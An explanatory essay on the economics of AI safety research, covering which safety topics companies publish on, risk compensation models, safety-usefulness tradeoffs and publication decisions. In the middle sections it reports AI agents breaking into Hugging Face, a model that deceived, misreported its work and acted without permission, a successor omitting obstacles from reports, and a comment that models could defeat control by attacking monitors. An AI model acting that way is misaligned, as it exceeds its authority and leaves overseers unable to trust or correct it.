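Safety by design means looking for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe than today's neural networks. Model organisms are simple models deliberately trained to have a fault, such as the deceptive models Anthropic proposed to study. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on control, which covers methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to.

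The four most common topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and all four offer some commercial benefit. Within research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that are nearly ready to use, such as RLHF, over more speculative ones such as debate. Strauss and colleagues found a focus on alignment and pre-release testing, which fits this pattern because both help a company launch a product.

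But usefulness doesn't explain everything. Only three papers are about honesty, despite its commercial value, perhaps because some of the work is still very theoretical. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its history and values more than any incentive common to all three companies. The search found no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because it missed relevant work at DeepMind.

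The researchers also judged the incentives in the table themselves, and may not have considered all of a company's reasons for publishing on a topic. The count leaves out unpublished research, and Delaney and colleagues note that a company may keep results private when they would help competitors build more capable systems. This makes the most profitable safety research the most likely to be missing, so private returns could influence companies' research more than their papers suggest.

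Some safety research brings the developer a private cost instead of a return. If a company's experiments with model organisms reveal a danger in its own products, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when those products cause harm. The experiments could also give governments evidence for stricter rules. If these risks cost the developer another 2, its loss on a project like A would rise from 6 to 8, while the benefit to everyone else would stay the same.

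Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without philanthropic, academic or government support. They didn't say outsiders should fund all three, because they hadn't judged how promising each one was.

Developers' incentives can also change quickly. A company has a stronger reason to pay for control once its own agents have attacked someone, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The count included no papers on control, but OpenAI's later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes several control measures, including stricter isolation of the model and monitoring of everything it does.

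### Safety as a selling point

A reputation for safety could give a company a private return even when its safety research doesn't improve its product. Delaney and colleagues argue that it attracts customers and skilled staff, and they cite surveys in which most people worried about AI risks and supported safety work. But the surveys don't measure how much more customers would pay for a safer product, and people who worry about AI may still buy the cheapest or most capable one.

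Preventing visible failures has some commercial value, since Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it publicised the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks. This suggests that the company expected customers, regulators or the public to care, but it doesn't show that the improvement increased sales.

Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see, so a company can benefit from a test that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. Paying an independent organisation to design the test only partly solves this, because the company may choose one with easier tests. Companies that want a good reputation can therefore fund a lot of evaluation research without funding evaluations that would expose serious problems.

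Two companies can also protect their reputations in opposite ways. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI delayed certain larger training runs further and restarted one on 28 August, once it had met new safety and security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios thought the difference might affect when each could release new models.

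### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a safety failure blocked one of OpenAI's main products. In October, the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, to handle complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, it confirmed that it had cancelled the release, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

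OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 had fallen short in tests of whether it followed human intentions. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

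GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to get "lazy" when a task was difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent can finish more work without help, but it may be less likely to stop when it reaches the limit of its authority.

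If research had solved this problem in time, OpenAI could have launched the model in October, so the research would have had a large private return, like project B. This is good evidence that a developer can have a commercial reason to pay for alignment research that doesn't raise a model's scores for programming or mathematics.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model is weaker evidence that it would give up a product to protect other people. Customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after several security incidents, so releasing the model could have damaged its reputation or brought tighter regulation. None of the reports shows how much each consideration mattered.

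OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September after concluding that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, which falls largely on outsiders. The company paid to strengthen its safeguards before the release, but it judged that the remaining risk didn't justify holding the model back.

The block on the newer version was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. OpenAI advertised that the new model followed users' directions more closely when producing documents and spreadsheets. This is again both a selling point and a form of alignment.

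GPT-6.2 was not clearly safer than the models before it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. Since the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show how much OpenAI had improved on the cancelled GPT-6.1.

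### When developers trade usefulness for safety efficiently

"For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, examines how developers make that trade-off. It starts with a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, which is its safety budget. Better safety technology gives this developer more safety for the same loss of usefulness. With a larger safety budget, the developer gives up more usefulness, for example by adding a burdensome safeguard or not releasing a model.

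Redwood thinks the model works well when the developer shares the safety researcher's beliefs and values but is in a hurry, for example because it is a year ahead of a competitor it considers dangerous. Such a developer will choose the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost.

A developer that cares less about safety can make equally efficient choices if well-informed staff bargain with it. Valuable employees might threaten to resign unless it makes changes, and the developer might accept changes up to some total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will ask for the ones that reduce risk most. They can also check whether the developer keeps its promises, because they work there.

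Pressure from people with other beliefs or priorities can produce worse choices. Suppose a developer will give up 4 units of usefulness and can choose from three measures.

| Measure | Usefulness given up | Reduction in risk | Approval from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor agents inside the company | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Test models longer before release | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Refuse more sensitive questions | 2 | 1 | 5 |

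A better safety technique doesn't help if a developer is responding to pressure from people who don't ask for it. A developer trying to reduce risk chooses monitoring and testing, which together reduce risk by 10 units. A developer trying to satisfy outsiders chooses testing and refusals, which earn it 8 units of approval but reduce risk by only 5. If monitoring reduced usefulness by half as much, the first developer would keep 1 more unit of usefulness, but the second would still choose testing and refusals.

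Redwood describes several ways this could happen. Employees may criticise a company over risks they haven't thought about carefully. External assessors have to focus on problems they can explain to their audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance that outsiders can verify, and companies may lobby to weaken them.

A law that limited the risk a company could impose each year would avoid some of these problems, because the company could choose the cheapest way to comply. Redwood doubts that such a law would work. It expects the annual risk of AI taking control from humans to be about 10% or 20%, so if a company passed a risk assessment under the law, Redwood would expect the assessment to be wrong. It also thinks a government that believed the risk was this high would demand much more drastic action than a limit. This argument depends heavily on Redwood's estimate, and someone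 who expected much lower risks could reasonably think a limit would work.

A larger safety budget can increase total risk, even for a developer that chooses efficiently. If a careful developer is ahead of a reckless one, slowing down reduces the risk from its own AI but may increase the risk from its rival's. A developer that already balances these risks correctly would increase total risk by giving up more usefulness. Asking for a larger budget makes sense if the developer is underestimating the danger from its own systems, or cares too little about the people who would bear it.

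Redwood also argues that capabilities research can increase the safety budget. As a reasonable developer gets further ahead, additional progress becomes less valuable to it, so it can spend more on safety. Redwood expects this effect to be weaker in practice because rivals soon learn about new methods from products, conversations, new employees or hacking.

In the example, the effect would be too small to justify project C. The payer spends 10 and gets back 13, leaving 3. If it spent all 3 on research as valuable as A, with benefits in proportion to the cost, it would produce 6 in safety benefits, a net gain of 3 for the group. The group would still be 4 worse off than if the payer had done neither project. The profits from capabilities research therefore justify it only if the developer actually spends the money on safety and the extra spending is large compared with the hazard.

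A developer has little commercial reason to fund research on model organisms, but the results could persuade it to spend more on other safety work. It may share a safety researcher's values but think an accident is less likely, and a convincing demonstration of the risk could change its mind.

When a developer isn't sincerely trying to reduce risk, Redwood favours techniques that outsiders can check. It thinks control has an advantage over alignment because an evaluator can more easily test whether safeguards stop a model from doing harm than whether the model has good intentions. A commenter on the post replied that models with better hacking abilities could defeat many cheap control techniques by attacking the software that monitors them.

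## Why safer technology can lead developers to take more risk

A developer with better safety technology can build the same system as before with less danger, or accept the old level of danger and build something more capable. When people take more risk because an activity has become safer, economists call it risk compensation. It can cancel some or all of a safety improvement, or even make the overall risk higher than it was before the improvement.

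### Evidence from cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in new cars. The economist Sam Peltzman looked for a fall in deaths and found none, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that the rules made accidents less harmful and that drivers responded by taking more risks. According to Robertson's (1977) *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

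Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the benefit of the devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985) used better data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no extra risk-taking. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most tests have found some offsetting, but that they relied on aggregate data, which are weak evidence of how individual drivers behaved.

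Safer cars probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than engineers expected. The same may not be true of AI, because a developer may gain much more from taking risks than the few minutes a commuter saves by driving recklessly.

### One developer and no rivals

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* examines how large the effect could be for a single AI developer. People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. At *C* = 0, there is no risk of catastrophe. Beyond that, each increase in *C* lowers the chance of survival at the same proportional rate, and doubling *S* halves that rate. The simplest formula with these properties is

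*P* = *e*^(−*C*/*S*)

where *P* is the chance of survival. The developer's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there isn't, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore (*C* + *k*)*P*.

A small increase in *C* raises the payoff from surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of surviving at a rate of 1/*S*. The developer stops when the two are equal:

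1/(*C* + *k*) = 1/*S*, so *C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is less than *k*, the developer takes no risk. Otherwise, the chance of survival is *e*^(*k*/*S* − 1), which falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive. The table uses *k* = 1, and its last two columns assume that the developer can't raise *C* above 3.

| Safety work | *C* with no limit | Survival | *C* with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
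| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

The developer is acting in its own interest. As *S* rises from 1 to 2 to 4, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89, because it values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. People who share the risk but not the gains are worse off.

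If the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe (*k* = 0), the chance of survival stays at 0.37 whatever *S* is. Without a limit on capability, safety work raises that chance only if the developer considers life without AI even worse than a catastrophe.

Aviation shows both halves of the pattern. Trammell notes that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements made flying worth the risk. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The limit of 3 in the table has the same effect, but safety work has to reach 6 before survival returns to the 0.61 it had when safety work was at 2.

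### What competition adds

Competition can cause risk compensation even when the developers gain nothing as a group. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. Each contributes half of the risk, so *P* = *e*^(−(*C*₁ + *C*₂)/2*S*). The first developer's expected payoff is *P* × *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂), and it stops adding capability when

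1/*C*₁ − 1/(*C*₁ + *C*₂) = 1/(2*S*)

If both choose the same level, this gives *C* = *S*, and the chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work is done. Both would do better by choosing levels close to zero, where each still has an even chance of the same prize with almost no danger. If neither can choose a level above 4, the chance of survival stays at 0.37 until *S* reaches 4, then rises to 0.61 at *S* = 8 and 0.90 at *S* = 40.

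*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential 2016 model of such races by Armstrong and others. In the model, safety slows each team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it to compete. In any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all players choose the same restrictions, even if some worry much more about catastrophe than others.

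Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled safety research directly. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model, explains that each level of safety allows a maximum level of performance. A breakthrough lets developers be safer at the same performance, but rivalry pushes them towards higher performance. They stop at a performance boundary, where going further would be prohibitively expensive.

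A small safety breakthrough may not reduce risk if developers are far from their maximum speed, because they can respond by going faster. A large one takes them to that maximum, and any safety gain they haven't offset by then reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, because such developers are already going as fast as they can.

Modeling Cooperation says a safety breakthrough can raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that it thinks are very unlikely to hold in practice. In Trammell's model, total risk rises whenever *k* is positive, safety work exceeds *k* and capability has no limit. In both models, safety research reduces risk as expected once developers reach a limit.

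Safety research can raise that limit if it also leads to new, higher-performing technology, an effect that Modeling Cooperation acknowledges its model leaves out. In the one-developer example with a limit of 3, raising *S* from 4 to 8 raises the probability of survival from 0.47 to 0.69. If the same research also raised the limit to 5, the probability would reach only 0.54. If the limit rose to 6, there would be no gain, and if it rose to 7, the probability would fall to 0.42. A capabilities externality can therefore do harm even when the developer is already building as much as it can.

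### When higher performance makes safety easier

So far, more capability has always meant more danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for the opposite. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between safety (*X*ₛ) and performance (*X*ₚ):

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

Here *s* is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, while *α* and *β* determine how quickly the returns on each diminish. If *θ* is positive, higher performance makes safety harder to achieve.

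If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its safety odds change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*), so they improve only if *α* > *θβ*. The next table shows the result for a developer that starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and doubles both kinds of spending, with *α* and *β* equal to 0.5.

| *θ* | Change in safety odds | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | × 1.68 | 87% |
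| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% |
| 1 | × 1.00 | 80% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 77% |

The same condition determines whether expensive computing power makes a race between identical developers safer. In the model, a higher price reduces the chance of disaster if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and increases it if *θ* is smaller.

A negative *θ* means that performance itself improves safety, which is a stronger condition than a negative alignment tax on a single technique. Jensen and colleagues suggest this could happen when only safe systems perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars. But *θ* may differ between risks. Buyers notice a car that crashes, so competition may reduce crashes. They have much less reason to notice that a model could help someone plan an attack. This danger may grow with capability.

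Jensen and colleagues also distinguish performance gained through investment from performance gained by using a system more boldly, such as letting a self-driving car leave the motorway for city streets. They expect bolder use to make safety harder to achieve, even if better engineering makes it easier.

### Models and an experiment from 2026

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first is very valuable. In their model, when more firms split a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) explains that a catastrophe would harm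 a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, more resources always bring such systems sooner but don't always make them more dangerous. When there are few competitors, a firm can use extra resources to spend more on safety as well.

Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, or may instead wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

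Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three developers. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three hope to gain. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety and chooses how much to put into capabilities research. Gan takes four of the starting numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which unrestrained development lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Most of the others are Gan's own assumptions. Gan also chooses the strength of the competition, rather than measuring it, so that racing developers put half of their computing power into capabilities research.

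Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the developers respond.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers keep the same pace | Computing power they choose for capabilities | Risk after they respond | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

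Developers race faster, but safety research still removes most of the risk it would have removed if their pace had stayed constant. This is partly because these developers have less room to respond than the developer in Trammell's model. They can reach a fixed level of capability sooner but can't go beyond it, and quadrupling their computing power only doubles their pace. These assumptions seem more realistic for a race lasting a year or two. Over a longer period, developers could use the extra safety to build something more dangerous than they had planned.

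In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased a participant's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

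Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe choices, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

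The first result is some evidence against strong risk compensation. If people behave the same way at 60% as at 90%, a technology that lowers the risk from 90% to 60% makes them safer. But the participants risked only their own winnings, while a developer puts other people in danger. A company with its own risk analysts may also pay closer attention to the odds than people playing a short game.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

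Risk compensation can occur only if a developer is holding back because of the danger. A commenter on Trammell's post argued that AI companies weren't holding back much, so there was little risk compensation to offset the benefits of safety work. Trammell largely agreed, but expected companies to hold back more as AI came to offer larger gains at greater risk.

OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs in the summer of 2026 and restarted one after meeting new safety requirements. Better safeguards therefore led to more capabilities work, as the theory predicts. They also made that work safer, so the episode doesn't show that total risk went up. Trammell suggests that RLHF, apart from any capabilities it added directly, may have had a similar effect by making companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

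In the models, developers also know how dangerous their systems are. Suppose that in the one-developer example the true value of *S* is 2 but the developer thinks it is 4. It chooses *C* = 3 instead of 1, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. A company that believes its own safetywashing could make this error, taking more risk without having made anything safer. A developer that doesn't notice a real improvement makes the opposite error. If *S* rises from 2 to 4 and the developer keeps *C* at 1, survival rises to 0.78.

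Risk compensation persists even when the developer's overconfidence is constant. If the developer always thinks *S* is twice its true value, survival falls from 0.37 to 0.22 as *S* rises from 1 to 2. Safety work still increases the risk, which is also higher throughout than it would be with an accurate estimate.

Developers also need time to respond, and until they do, safety work reduces risk. In the example, the chance of survival would be 0.78 until the developer reacted and 0.47 afterwards. A delay of years may give researchers time to find something better or governments time to pass a law. The delay also makes the effect hard to detect, because a researcher who sees no change in the months after publishing a method can't rule out a later one. The response may sometimes be quick. OpenAI released a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months after cancelling it.

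Whether safety work could increase total risk depends most on how far capability is from its limit. Trammell cites studies of NASCAR, an American motor-racing series, where the evidence for risk compensation seems especially strong. A racing driver, unlike most drivers, can gain a lot from going slightly faster. Frontier developers are in a similar position when a small lead brings customers and investment.

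Chips, electricity and money limit what a developer can build this year, so small safety improvements may carry less risk than they do in Trammell's model without a limit. But these limits keep rising, which gives developers more room to offset safety improvements later by taking more risk.

### Safety floors and agreed pacing

Rules can change how much of a safety improvement developers turn into capability. A safety floor might require a minimum chance of survival, while an agreed pace would limit capability. The table shows both rules applied to the one-developer example, again with *k* = 1.

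| Safety work | No rule | Survival of at least 0.9 | Capability limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *C* = 1, survival 0.61 | *C* = 0.21, survival 0.90 | *C* = 1, survival 0.61 |
| 4 | *C* = 3, survival 0.47 | *C* = 0.42, survival 0.90 | *C* = 1, survival 0.78 |
| 8 | *C* = 7, survival 0.42 | *C* = 0.84, survival 0.90 | *C* = 1, survival 0.88 |

Under the floor on survival, developers use all the gains from further safety work to increase capability. Risk doesn't fall, but it can't rise either, and people get more use from AI. Under the limit on capability, those gains all go toward reducing risk. The floor also requires someone to measure the chance of catastrophe, which is much harder than measuring computing power.

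A rule can instead require a minimum level of safety effort, but this leaves developers free to go faster. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The developers put all the rest into capabilities research, leaving nothing for customers. No real company could do this for long, so the model probably exaggerates how developers would respond. It leaves out the revenue from customers, which would give developers a reason to keep some computing power for serving them.

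Voluntary minimum safety standards are also hard to keep when rivals don't have them. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

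That September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a shared commitment to safety controls. Gan describes four layers: controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI.

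Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. This follows from the model's assumption that the accord can affect only safety effort. An auditor's warning could also lead a board to delay a release, but the accord doesn't oblige a company to act on such a warning or publish it. The model also doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

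A common rule on speed does much better in Gan's model. The rule that is best for the developers as a group nearly halts capabilities research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. Development then takes 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If the rule can delay development by no more than a year, the risk falls only to 47%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the rule without a time limit lowers it to 3.8%.

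The 2026 models differ on what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to a safer pace. In Gan's model, when one developer cuts its capabilities research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. With a smaller prize, rivals might even speed up in response to slight restraint.

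Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would keep to a safe pace out of self-interest. A safety threshold rises steadily, and there is no danger unless one of them gets ahead of it. Let *g* be the speed of the threshold as a fraction of the companies' top speed, *m* the rate at which their profits grow if both race, and *λ* the rate at which disaster strikes if they do. If *λ* is constant, two equally advanced companies that start at the threshold earn at least as much by staying there as by racing when

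*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)*m*

Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year at top speed, and the threshold moves at 40% of that speed. Staying at the threshold pays only if the risk from racing is at least 6% a year, so if the risk is 5%, the companies would rather race. If research raises the threshold's speed to 60% of top speed, the cutoff falls to 4%, and they would rather stay at the threshold. But if other research then lowers the risk from racing to 3%, they would rather go back to racing.

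Safety research that lets developers build more capable systems safely therefore makes pacing more attractive, while research that makes going too fast less dangerous makes racing more attractive.

Companies that want to pace together may still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can persist, because each company does best by copying the other. Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a company that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

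That problem helps explain the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on the tools needed for an agreed pace. Tools that revealed a secret training run early would reduce the advantage of breaking an agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for pacing that month, with support from the heads of several rival companies. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

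An agreed pace also depends on safety research. In Gan's model, delay helps because knowledge of how to make AI safe builds up in the meantime. Without that learning, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, so developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

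## Whether to publish safety research that also advances capabilities

A developer that keeps a safety method secret can use it only on its own systems. If it publishes the method, its rivals can make their systems safer too, but they also get any capability gains the method brings. Publishing is usually an easy choice if there are no such gains. Otherwise, the choice depends on who would use the method for safety, who would use it for capabilities, and how soon they would have found it on their own.

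### Weighing a single finding

Publishing a finding reduces total risk when

*q* × *R* > *a* × *d*

Here *R* is how much the finding would reduce the risk of catastrophe if other developers adopted it, and *q* is the chance that they will. On the other side, *a* is how many years sooner the frontier advances because of publication, and *d* is how much a one-year delay would reduce the risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finding would cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points if others adopted it, and that there is a 40% chance they will. The expected reduction is 0.02 points. But publishing would also bring the frontier forward by a week. If a year's delay would cut the risk by one percentage point, losing a week adds 1/52 of a point, or about 0.019. Publishing would therefore reduce the risk by less than 0.001 points overall, and would increase it if the chance of adoption were below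 about 38%.

Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to settle such a close case. The value of delay is especially disputed, as it was when Christiano and Habryka argued over RLHF. Someone who thinks a year's delay is worth only half a point would halve the estimated harm from publishing, and so would publish.

When a leading developer estimates how much publishing a method would speed up capabilities, it should also leave out the acceleration it would cause by using the method itself. If it trains its next model with the method, the frontier advances whether or not it publishes. Publication then mostly helps competitors that are behind, which may still increase the risk by making the race closer.

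### When others would find it anyway

Other researchers may make the same discovery later, in which case publication only makes the benefit and the harm come sooner. Suppose the first AI system able to cause a catastrophe is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years. If others would make the discovery after one year, publication matters only if the system arrives during that year, which has a 20% chance. The expected benefit and harm are then each a fifth of what they would be if no one else would make the discovery.

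The balance changes if others would find the safety use and the capability use at different times. The table continues the invented example, with values in thousandths of a percentage point.

| Others find the safety use | Others find the capability use | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not within five years | Not within five years | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| After 1 year | After 1 year | 4 | 4 | 0 |
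| After 3 years | After 6 months | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| After 6 months | After 3 years | 2 | 12 | −10 |

Far more people look for capability gains than for safety methods, so others may often find the capability use before safety researchers do, which favours publication. But safety researchers could find it first if it depends on a deep theoretical insight that nobody working on capabilities was looking for.

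Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, agree that publishing a finding does less harm if the people who might misuse it could discover it themselves. But they don't think researchers should use the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If ten groups reason this way, all ten publish, even if each would prefer that none did. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow. This is good advice for groups that can hold one another to a norm, but it is less useful if some capable groups would ignore the norm.

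### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

In 2019, OpenAI at first held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works for software because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it over the internet.

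Many dangers from AI have no such patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only the effect on security, leaving aside benefits such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories.

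They also expect a publication to help some groups much more than others. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. An insight about training may most help developers just behind the frontier. Code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model. A researcher can therefore change who benefits by choosing what to release.

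Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their approach also applies to people who cause harm by using a technology carelessly. The approach is more favourable to publishing entangled safety research than to publishing AI research in general, because the fix is often a change to the model itself. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can make that change for every customer at once, much like a software patch, but it can't change copies of a model whose weights it has already published.

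### Two policies of secrecy

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its new results inside the organisation unless it had a specific reason to release them. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explains that MIRI was looking for new theoretical foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and direct. MIRI couldn't predict what else such a theory might make possible.

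Soares compares interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the largest possible error in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares wanted to spread MIRI's results as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but he was much less sure about doing so if they were more like probability theory.

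MIRI also hoped secrecy would help the research itself. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether sharing them would be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders and more difficulty recruiting staff and raising money. Funding did continue for a while. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 and didn't hold a formal fundraiser that winter.

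MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether it failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI later decided that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader complained that the organization was hard to judge because it had withheld so much of its work. An employee replied that secrecy wasn't why MIRI didn't publish full lists of its projects. The employee considered the agent-foundations research, much of which is public, a clear success, but said that a large research push around 2020 had produced essentially nothing. Because of the secrecy, few outsiders could check the theory or help MIRI find out what had gone wrong. This doesn't show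 that secrecy caused the failure, since ambitious theoretical projects often fail in public too.

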